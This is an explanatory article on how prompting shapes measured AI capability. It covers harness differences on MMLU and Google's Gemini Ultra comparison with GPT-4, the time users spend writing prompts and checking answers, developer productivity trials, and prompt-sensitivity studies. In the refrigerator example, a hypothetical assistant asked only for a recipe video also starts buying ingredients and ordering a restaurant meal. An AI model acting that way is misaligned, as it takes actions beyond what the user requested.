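# How Prompting Affects Measured AI Capability

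## What is a prompt, and how does it enter a capability score?

A prompt is everything a person or program gives an AI model as input for a task: the instructions, any examples, attached material and the question itself. The model's output depends on all of it. Since nobody can test a model without prompting it, every published score measures the model together with the prompts used in the test.

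Large language models are the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, called such a model "a box that takes in text and generates text". Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves some randomness, which is one reason the same prompt can produce different replies, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Ask the AI*, a survey of prompting for ordinary users. After its basic training, a model simply continues a text. Developers train chat models further so that they answer a question instead of adding more questions to it. Some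 models also accept images, video and audio files, which Google's Gemini Team (2023), in *Gemini*, listed as inputs for its Gemini models.

### The parts of a prompt

A prompt can have several parts, though few prompts have all of them. *System instructions* are lasting instructions from whoever built the product, and the user often never sees them. They might say, for example, that the model is a bank's help desk and must not recommend investments. The *task instruction* states the job: summarise, translate, choose one option. *Examples* are sample questions with the answers filled in. *Context* is material to work from, such as a contract or a photograph. The *question* is the particular item to deal with, and the *required format* is the form the reply must take, such as a table or a single letter.

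In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) found much the same parts in 57,640 prompts from public software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They recorded general instructions, the question, supporting context and the requested output, and separated the messages by role (system, user or assistant). A prompt template is a reusable prompt in which programmers write some of these parts once and leave gaps for the rest, which the software fills each time it runs. The context was text in 78% of cases and the output was text in over 97%, while about 2% of prompts took in only an image and asked for text. These shares describe published code and may differ for prompts that people type into chat windows or that companies keep private.

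### From one question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most cited benchmarks. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and 14,079 of them form the test set. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

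One question in MMLU's foreign policy section asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The right answer is A, that it damaged support for the American model of capitalism. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, traces this question through three evaluation set-ups, or harnesses. A harness is the code and the choices that turn benchmark questions into prompts and outputs into a score. The three were the original code from MMLU's authors, Stanford University's HELM, and a harness from the non-profit EleutherAI.

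The question first goes into a template. In the original code, the prompt opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about the subject, followed by the question, the four lettered options, and the word "Answer:". HELM added the label "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's template also used that label, but added "Choices:" above the options and left out the opening line. All three wordings are reasonable, and the list of questions and answers does not specify which to use.

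The evaluator also chooses what to put before the question, including any solved examples. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, while a few-shot prompt has several ("5-shot" means five). Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, both without examples and with five fixed examples per subject. Its largest version scored about 37.7% without examples and 43.9% with them. Different harnesses can also present the same five examples in different orders.

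A prompt can also ask for intermediate reasoning steps before the final answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. This makes outputs longer and therefore more expensive. The original MMLU procedure did not allow for it, because the code looked only at the token directly after "Answer:", but later evaluators added it. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) says that MMLU places few restrictions on the prompting method, and that this makes accuracy figures for different models "deceptively difficult" to compare.

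Next the harness has to get an answer out of the model, and here the three programs differed more than in their wording:

- The original code compared the probabilities of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and took the highest. If the model's likeliest next word was something else entirely, that did not matter.
- HELM let the model generate text and checked whether the text was the right letter. A model that produced some other word got no credit.
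- EleutherAI's harness, as it stood in January 2023, computed the probability of each whole answer, letter and wording together. It did so by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities: log p(first token) + log p(second token given the first), and so on to the end of the option. Each further token can only lower the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so the evaluator must also decide whether to divide by the number of tokens.

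The harness then marks each answer right or wrong and averages the marks. Evaluators can average over all MMLU questions or average the 57 subject scores. Some subjects have more questions than others, so the first method gives those subjects more weight. Some evaluators also run only part of the test. HELM Lite, a version of Stanford's leaderboard, uses only five subjects, and its MMLU scores often differ from those for the full test.

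LLaMA-65B, a model from Meta, scored 63.6% on MMLU with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness. Falcon-40B, a competitor, scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%. LLaMA led by seven or eight points with the first two programs and trailed by four with EleutherAI's. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weak model on this test, scored higher with EleutherAI's harness (33.3%) than with the original code (26.2%), so the harness was not simply harsher. Because the programs differed in both template and answer extraction, we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed to the differences. The EleutherAI community later rewrote its MMLU code to match the original.

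Sometimes the model maker's interface limits how an evaluator can prompt the model. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tried to run the whole test on many models with identical prompts, but had to make exceptions for Anthropic's models. The interface for Claude 3 did not provide token probabilities, so they could not use the original method of reading the answer. Claude 3 also tended to reply in full sentences despite the five examples in the prompt, so they added an instruction to answer with only a single letter. The interface for Claude 2 accepted only dialogue, so they reformatted the prompt as one.

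They then compared their scores for 25 models with the published ones. Eighteen were within two points. The other seven were lower than the published scores, by as much as five points. Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% against a reported 78.5%, and GPT-4 scored 82.4% against 86.4%. Prompting may not explain all of these gaps, because some companies had tested internal versions of their models that outsiders could not use. But many developers had also published too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test exactly, so no one could tell how much of the difference came from prompting.

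### Capability and performance

Performance is what a model does under a particular prompt, while capability is what it can do under some suitable prompt, excluding prompts that give the answer away. A benchmark score measures performance, but people mostly read it as a measure of capability.

A high score is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one. If a model answers 90% of hard questions correctly under some prompt, guessing cannot explain the result, and the model has the capability unless it saw the answers during training. If it answers 40% correctly, it may not know the other answers, or it may have written a sentence where the harness required a letter. Liang and colleagues, who tested 30 models with the same simple prompts, cautioned that a model that did poorly in their tests might do well in other contexts. They wrote that more elaborate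 prompting would certainly have raised some scores, but that they wanted to encourage models that respond to plain language without "model-specific incantations".

That is a sensible aim for a test of everyday usefulness. But someone checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know the best performance a determined user could get from it, and a plain prompt may produce much weaker performance.

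### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model, and announced that it was the first to beat human experts on MMLU. Its main rival was OpenAI's GPT-4. The main results table in the *Gemini* report gives two MMLU scores for each model, shown in the first and last rows below. The middle rows come from an appendix.

| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
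|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples (5-shot) | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One direct answer, no reasoning steps | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 chains of thought with "uncertainty routing" | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Gemini Ultra led by 2.75 points under the last method and trailed by 2.7 points with five examples. It also trailed under the two methods in the appendix.

Uncertainty routing, which was new, has the model answer the same question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agree, the harness takes the majority answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gives directly, without reasoning. If the threshold were 60%, for example, the harness would record option B if 24 of the 32 answers were B, but would use the direct answer if B were the most common answer with only 12. Google's team reasoned that chains of thought can do harm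 on questions where a model's answers are inconsistent. The full test takes about 450,000 reasoned answers with this method, compared with about 14,000 short answers with the 5-shot method.

The two models gained from different parts of this procedure. GPT-4 rose from 84.2% to 87.3% with the 32 chains of thought, and routing added nothing. Gemini Ultra gained one point from the chains alone and another five from routing. Google was fair to GPT-4 in that it tuned the threshold separately for each model on a separate set of questions. But Google's own researchers had developed the technique while evaluating Gemini, and one developed around GPT-4 might have favoured GPT-4.

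The claim about human experts depends on the same row. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where available and educated guesses elsewhere. Gemini Ultra scored a quarter of a point above that estimate with routing, and about five points or more below it with every other method in the table.

The report printed both pairs of scores, but Google's publicity was less even-handed. Its web page for Gemini set Ultra's 90.0%, obtained with routing, beside GPT-4's 86.4%, obtained with five examples. Google mentioned in a footnote that the earlier models' evaluations "use different prompting techniques". A Google blog post paired the same scores, and Mai and Liang objected that this was "not a controlled comparison".

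Outside researchers soon found that the score of Gemini Pro, the second-largest model in the family, also depended on the prompting method. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), Gemini Pro scored 65.2% with five examples and 62.1% with chain-of-thought prompting, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 67.8% to 70.1%. Changing the method widened the gap between them from under three points to eight. Google's own score for Gemini Pro with five examples was 71.8%, more than six points above the outside researchers' result with nominally the same method.

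Whether GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra was better at MMLU in December 2023 depends on the method used to test them. GPT-4 scored higher when each model gave one answer per question, by 0.2 to 2.7 points depending on the prompt, but Gemini Ultra scored higher when the method collected 32 answers to each question and routed them.

MMLU no longer separates the best models. Frontier systems now meet or exceed the human level on it, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Developers have also largely solved MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question instead of four. In early 2026 the top 15 models all scored between 87% and 91.2% on it, a range of about four points. Stanford HAI estimates that varying the prompt moves an MMLU-Pro score by around two points, which is enough to reorder most of that list.

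## What does a person do and spend when working by prompt?

A person using a model for a task has to work out what to ask for, write the prompt, find the useful part of the reply and judge whether it is right. They do this without a benchmark evaluator's harness and usually without an answer key. Benchmark scores leave out the time this takes, even though that time often determines whether the model was worth using.

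### The six steps

*Your Prompt is My Command* (Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of prompting into six steps. Its example is a person who wants to cook something from what is in her refrigerator, using an AI system that accepts photographs and speech.

1. She forms an aim: a video recipe for a meal she can make with the food she has.
2. She wraps the aim in a prompt. She photographs the contents of the refrigerator and asks aloud what she can make with them. This choice rests on her mental model of the system, meaning her beliefs about what it can do and how it responds to different requests. If she doubted that it could recognise food in a photograph, she would type a list instead.
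3. She runs the system and waits. Someone, perhaps not her, pays for the computing.
4. She unwraps and validates the output. The system has produced a video recipe for a potato omelette, but it has also set about buying more ingredients and ordering a finished dish from a restaurant. She stops the orders, keeps the video and checks that she has enough eggs.
5. She uses the result, and lives with the consequences if the recipe is bad.
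6. She updates her mental model. The system tends to buy things, so next time she will make it clearer that she only wants a video.

Many tasks take several rounds of prompting. Someone using an image generator may ask for a room, then mark one corner and ask for a plant there, so that each output becomes part of the next prompt. When a round goes badly, the user often cannot tell whether the prompt was poorly worded, the system lacks the ability, or its training data contained nothing similar.

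### The gulf of envisioning

The first two steps can be hard, even though the user only has to say what they want. Research on human-computer interaction, following the design theorist Donald Norman, has long described two gaps between people and machines. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of finding out how to make a machine do something, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of interpreting what it did. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because there are no menus to learn, but open a third gap, the gulf of envisioning. This is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model needs to produce a good result.

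Their example is a retirement toast. A user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably get something generic. A better prompt would say that Taylor is a best friend and ask for a warm toast of about five minutes, with one humorous twist, that wishes Taylor well on the golf course. The user doesn't have to learn any commands to write that prompt, but does have to think about the toast first.

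Subramonyam and colleagues split the difficulty into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to spell out the task. Someone who wants two pages cut to one has to decide beforehand what to keep and what to drop, which people normally do while writing. The instruction gap is not knowing which words will get the desired effect, for instance whether "punchy" will help. The intentionality gap appears when the model returns a draft. A user who planned nothing has no standard of their own to judge it by, so they cannot easily tell whether the model could do better. Saving effort in the first two steps can therefore lead to extra effort in the fourth.

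A user can plan carefully and put everything in one prompt, or type something short and improve the result over several rounds. Each further round takes time for reading and rewriting. The user may also become attached to the first version and polish it instead of considering a different one, a risk psychologists know from other creative work. If any decent result will do, the short prompt is the sensible choice.

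This account draws on cognitive psychology and an analysis of three existing interfaces. It does not measure how much time planning takes or how much it improves the result. The terms have also changed. Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, use "intentionality gap" for not knowing what the task should be and "capability gap" for not knowing what to expect from the output, which nearly reverses the earlier usage. The underlying problem has persisted through several generations of models, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as a core challenge, calling both for interfaces that help people specify what they want and for models that understand them better.

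### Benefits and costs

Schellaert and colleagues list two benefits and six costs of working by prompt. They link each one mainly to either the task or the system. The examples in the third column are invented.

| Benefit (+) or cost (−) | What it covers | For the hungry cook | Depends mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service (+) | The value of the answer, compared with doing the work oneself | No searching through cookbooks | Task |
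| Reusability (+) | Repeated use of the same template, which repays the effort of learning | The same question works every evening | Task |
| Templating the prompt (−) | Devising a prompt and anticipating the form of the reply | Settling on a photograph plus a question | System |
| Wrapping and unwrapping (−) | Putting each new case into the template and getting the answer out | Taking today's photograph, finding the recipe in the reply | System |
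| Validation (−) | Checking that the answer is right, or at least fit for purpose | Comparing the ingredients with the shelves | Task |
| Incorrect or unsafe results (−) | Harm from using a bad answer, including side effects | An allergic reaction, an unwanted delivery | Task |
| Miscalibration (−) | Misplaced trust when the system's stated confidence is wrong | Believing a confident "contains no nuts" | System |
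| User's training (−) | Building and updating the mental model | Learning that the system places orders | System |

These items trade off against each other. A reusable template saves the user from devising a new prompt for each case, but it fits each case less well than a tailored prompt would. A template is worth the work for someone who sends fifty similar requests a week, but is of little use to someone who sends fifty unrelated ones. Similarly, making unwrapping easier can make validation harder. Asking for "only the final number" makes the answer easy to extract, but it also removes the working that would have let the user spot a mistake.

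Users also weigh the effort of checking an answer against the consequences of a mistake, and this balance depends more on the task than on the model. Images of chairs shaped like avocados, an early showpiece for image generators, are hard to make or find but easy to check. Using a model to work out a sale price brings little benefit because a calculator is quick and reliable. A mistake in the dose of a prescribed drug could be so harmful that the user has to check the answer thoroughly, and prompting may then save no effort.

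Miscalibration causes harm by changing how much people check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI model as the checker. The model reviewed short financial briefs of nine figures each and could look up the original company filings. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When the prompt stated the true error rate, the model caught every wrong figure. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. The experiment included no people, so it supports only a guess about them, but checking less when you expect few errors isn't peculiar to AI.

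Schellaert and colleagues wanted all eight of these quantities to count in judging how useful a system is to a particular person, but they did not estimate any of them.

### Comparing the model with doing it by hand

An earlier paper with several of the same authors had already put most of these costs into an equation. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022), Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues compare the cost of doing a task *n* times without a model and with one. In simplified form, where every term except D is an average per case, the two costs are:

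C(by hand) = n × [L + βG]

C(with model) = αD + n × [L′ + γ(W + U) + δV]

G is the effort of producing an answer by hand. L is the loss, or how far the answer falls short of being useful, from 0 (fully useful) to 1 (useless). L′ is the loss of the answer obtained with the model.

D is the effort of devising the prompt template and a way of reading the replies. It stands outside the brackets because the user does this once, while the other terms recur with every case. W is wrapping, such as turning 13 + 2 into "The sum of 13 and 2 is:". U is unwrapping, which takes no effort if the model returns "15" but some if it returns a sentence containing 15. V is validation. The Greek letters are weights, needed because seconds of effort and lost quality have no common unit.

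Suppose an office worker has to summarise customer emails in one line each, which takes 60 seconds per email by hand. Devising a prompt template takes 120 seconds. Putting each email into the template, extracting the summary from the output and checking it then takes 45 seconds. For n emails, the two methods take the same time when 120 + 45n = 60n, which gives n = 8. For fewer emails, writing the summaries by hand is faster.

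If the worker catches a mistake in 10% of the model's summaries and redoes those by hand, each email takes an average of 6 seconds longer. The equation becomes 120 + 51n = 60n, so the model saves time only from the 14th email on.

| Emails | By hand | With model, no errors | With model, 10% redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 s | 165 s | 171 s |
| 8 | 480 s | 480 s | 528 s |
| 14 | 840 s | 750 s | 834 s |
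| 50 | 3,000 s | 2,370 s | 2,670 s |

Even with 50 emails, the saving in the last column is only 11%. If the worker has to redo a quarter of the summaries, each email takes 60 seconds with or without the template, so the worker never recovers the time spent on the template. Tailoring the prompt to each email could at best eliminate the redoing, so it can save time only if it takes less than 6 seconds per email.

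All of this assumes that the worker catches every mistake. If some slip through, the comparison must give each one a weight in minutes, which the Greek letters represent. Instead of choosing a weight, Lijo calculates the one at which the decision flips, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks that end with an error.

He applies this to an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task the experimenters chose because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher, so the group saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong answer (11.5 / 0.245). Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if correcting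 a wrong answer later would take less than 47 minutes, and few clients would accept that. Consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview took longer, at 30.9 minutes, but 70.6% were right.

### The GPT-3 experiment

Moreno Casares and colleagues also tried to measure every term in their equation, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They recruited volunteers through social networks and internet forums and randomly divided them into two groups. The 36 people in the first group wrote prompts for four kinds of task, with three cases of increasing difficulty in each. The researchers ran the 432 prompts through GPT-3 and sent each person the replies to their own prompts, so that they could extract the answers and rate their usefulness. The 34 people in the second group did the same tasks by hand and rated their own answers.

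The tasks were calculating a discounted price, writing to a customer about the outcome of an investment, proposing a dish from a list of ingredients and utensils, and writing a song about animals for a two-year-old. The researchers measured effort in seconds. They counted the time for the first case of each task as devising plus wrapping (D + W), and the time for the second and third as wrapping alone. They used medians because some volunteers stepped away partway through the questionnaire. They converted ratings on a five-point scale into losses, from 0 for a rating of 5 to 1 for a rating of 1.

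| Task | Loss with GPT-3 | Loss by hand | Time with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 0.61 | 0.31 | Longer |
| Customer email | 0.59 | 0.38 | Longer |
| Recipe | 0.35 | 0.35 | Longer |
| Song | 0.47 | 0.47 | No clear difference |

For the first two tasks, using GPT-3 took more time and gave worse results. For recipes, it took more time and gave results that people rated equally useful. Songs, which are easy to ask for and judge but slow to write, were the only task where using the model worked out about as well as working without it. The prompts caused some of the trouble. A third of the customer email prompts lacked the information anyone would need to write the message, compared with at most 14% for the other tasks.

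The researchers also wanted to know whether GPT-3 failed because it misunderstood the request or because it lacked the ability. They consider misunderstanding the greater danger, since a capable system may then competently do the wrong thing. For example, when asked for the ingredients of a "brownie bomb", it might explain how to build a real bomb. To distinguish the two causes, they looked at how the loss changes with difficulty. If a model does well on the easiest cases and gets worse as they get harder, it has understood the request but lacks the ability to handle the harder cases. If it fails even on trivial cases, misunderstanding is a likely cause.

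For this test, a member of the research team rated the answers, because the volunteers had marked down correct answers to trivial questions as not very useful. On the discount task, the loss rose with difficulty but was already 0.71 for the easiest case, which the researchers took as a sign that GPT-3 often failed to understand what it was asked. Under their own framework, however, a model with no arithmetic ability would also fail the easiest case. The other three tasks showed no clear trend, so the method could not distinguish a failure to understand from a lack of ability on those tasks.

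The design probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage in two ways. Volunteers wrote all their prompts before seeing any reply, so they could not correct a bad prompt as people normally do. And with only three cases per task, they had little chance to make up the time spent devising a template. The recipe comparison was also uneven, because people working by hand mostly just named a dish, while GPT-3 often wrote out a whole recipe, sometimes with ingredients that were not on the list. GPT-3 is now long out of date, but the experiment is still a rare case of researchers timing the prompt, the reading and the checking separately, and comparing the total with the time taken by hand.

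### What programmers spend now

The best recent measurements of this time and effort come from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

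The tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers labelled screen recordings in ten-second steps to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent the rest prompting, waiting, reading output, and sometimes doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

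The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A rejected suggestion takes the most time and effort, because the developer has already written the prompt and checked the output, and still has to do the work or prompt again. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and writing the code himself.

Doing the work by hand also took these developers unusually little effort. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Much of what they knew about the code was not written down, which made prompting harder. One of them said such knowledge was very hard to give the model as context.

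The widely cited 19% figure is uncertain. Becker and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Lijo re-analysed their data with a method meant for small groups and got an interval that just includes zero. When he compared total hours instead of typical tasks, he found a slowdown of 24%. Each developer did each task either with AI or without it, so the data are compatible with AI having helped with as few as 3% or as many as 82% of the tasks.

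In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers returning from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most.

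Timing the work has become harder too. Some developers in the second trial worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, then could not say how long the first task had taken them. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates people's working time from the messages they typed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It covers only seven METR staff in one month, and in advanced set-ups an agent can write messages that look exactly like a person's.

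The time the same work would take by hand is also becoming hypothetical. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how many hours engineers spent on the software behind OpenAI's Codex agent and how many they would have needed without AI. It warns that the difference overstates the gain, because nobody would have written some of the code by hand when doing so was too expensive. METR addressed the same problem in a survey of technical workers by asking separately how much faster AI makes them and how much more valuable it makes their work.

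### When the agent works for hours

An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, for example by reading files, changing code and running tests. When an agent works for hours on one prompt, the person's effort shifts mostly to checking the output. A request for a large feature need not be much longer than a request for a small one, but it produces far more to check. The waiting time matters less, because the person can do something else meanwhile.

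Lijo expresses this as a ceiling on speedup. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and a person spends P minutes specifying it, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking, then the work can go at most H / (P + L + V) times faster, however good the model is. He applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Its tasks take a human expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a result takes 109. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes for a draft, which is why OpenAI could announce that models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. But if an expert reviews every draft, the speedup cannot exceed 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6, even if every draft is perfect and writing the prompt takes no time. Review makes up 96% of that time, so a faster model would hardly help. If the expert redoes the whole task whenever the draft is not better than their own work, the speedup falls to 1.12.

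A more accurate model helps people more because they can check its work less. Lijo works out how much checking is worthwhile under simple assumptions. Suppose finding a mistake takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of drafts contain a mistake, and 50 seconds if 1% do. Below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves. In the first two cases, about 0.85% of the finished work still contains a mistake, because the person uses the better model to save time rather than to raise quality. The exact figures assume that the chance of finding a mistake levels off smoothly with time, but the AI reviewer in his experiment almost always checked either everything or nothing.

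The cost equation assumes that the person who writes the prompt also validates the result. In software companies, a programmer often submits a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) and a colleague reviews it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to the tools themselves. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

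Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were twice as many per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure would not reveal slower damage such as code that nobody understands.

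Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Changes that were too large had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Authors who could not explain their own code had become more common for 49% and less common for 26%. One reviewer who had tried to correct an agent's work through its nominal author complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". That author had saved time by skipping step four, which the reviewer then had to do. Only 9% of the people invited to the survey responded, and those with strong feelings about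 reviewing may have been more likely to do so.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites measurements from 22,000 developers in which review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual output, but the figures come from Faros AI, a company that sells such measurements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of ordinary pull requests had a review from someone other than their author, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those showing traces of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for who contributed the changes, so it may reflect a few prolific contributors more than a general habit of skipping review of AI code. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it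 had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

One possible remedy is to have another model do the checking, and 82% of the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed had used AI for reviewing. Most of them thought it made their reviews faster and better. But those who used it found it no easier to keep up than those who did not, possibly because the people with the most to review were the first to try it. People are increasingly left with the judgments that require knowing a change's purpose. In the survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards questions of design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

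The remedies that developers rated most helpful included moving work back to the author, who checks the agent's output before a colleague sees it, and having the organisation write down what experienced staff know so that AI tools can use it. Writing such documents is effectively prompting. The company writes the context once and uses it in thousands of later prompts, much as the office worker spent 120 seconds on a template.

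## How much does a score change when the same question is put differently?

Prompt sensitivity is how far outputs or scores change when the prompt changes but the task does not. Researchers measure it by giving a model the same questions several times and altering only the presentation. Most of their experiments change one of four things:

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
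| Layout | passage: … answer: … | passage … answer … |
| Wording | Write a word that excludes the letter "e". | Write a word that lacks the letter "e". |
| Order of examples | A solved question about rivers, then one about kings | The one about kings, then the one about rivers |
| Order of options | A. Paris, B. Rome | A. Rome, B. Paris |

To a person, the two versions in each row are the same task, but older models sometimes did well on one and failed the other. How serious the problem looks also depends on the scoring method, because the same answers can give a high average across several versions but a low share of questions that the model gets right in every version.

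### Layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested formatting changes that most people would hardly notice. They wrote rules for generating plausible layouts, each made up of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", separators such as colons or line breaks, and slots for the text. The rules varied the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering of options (A and B, or I and II). The task, the solved examples and their order stayed the same.

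"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten randomly chosen prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and measured the spread in accuracy between the best layout and the worst. The models were several sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and two versions of Falcon-7B. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 set-up, and the largest spread was 76 points. The median is a better guide to an ordinary task than the 76-point maximum, which is the figure people usually quote. Both figures would grow with more layouts, since a larger sample is more likely to include a very good or very bad one.

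One task was to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. The model scored 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would score 25%, so with the colons the model must have been biased towards particular wrong answers. In another task, changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

Larger models were also sensitive to layout. Across 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5's spread reached 56 points on its worst task. OpenAI did not give the researchers full token probabilities, so they had to score the two models differently, which makes the comparison rough.

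Layout also changed which model came out ahead. Sclar and colleagues changed the layout in cases where one model had beaten another by at least two points. About 14% of the time, the other model then won by at least two points. This happened both between LLaMA-2-13B and the much larger LLaMA-2-70B and between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair, both the original and the reversed results were statistically significant, so most of those reversals were probably not due to chance.

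A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so evaluators cannot solve this by using one good layout for every model. Improving a layout step by step is also difficult. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three scores were in random order. They recommended reporting a range of scores over several layouts instead of a single score.

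### Wording

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early test of wording. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, then checked the results by hand and discarded about one in eight. This left around 240 wordings for each of ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, and around 175 for each of 15 harder reasoning tasks. For 14 other tasks, they used a handful of human-written instructions. They ran 16 open models on up to 100 questions per wording and tested four OpenAI models on a smaller scale.

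Changing one word in an instruction could change a score greatly, and in opposite directions for closely related models. When asked to write a word without a given letter, Google's Flan-T5-XL scored 19% if the instruction said "excludes" and 81% if it said "lacks". The same change took the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%. The percentages fit a test of 26 questions, one per letter of the alphabet, so Flan-T5-XL went from 5 right answers to 21. These pairs of instructions are extreme, but across all the pairs that differed only in this word, Flan-T5-XL gained 46 points on average and Flan-T5-large lost 28. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, putting the words in quotation marks raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 4% to 70%.

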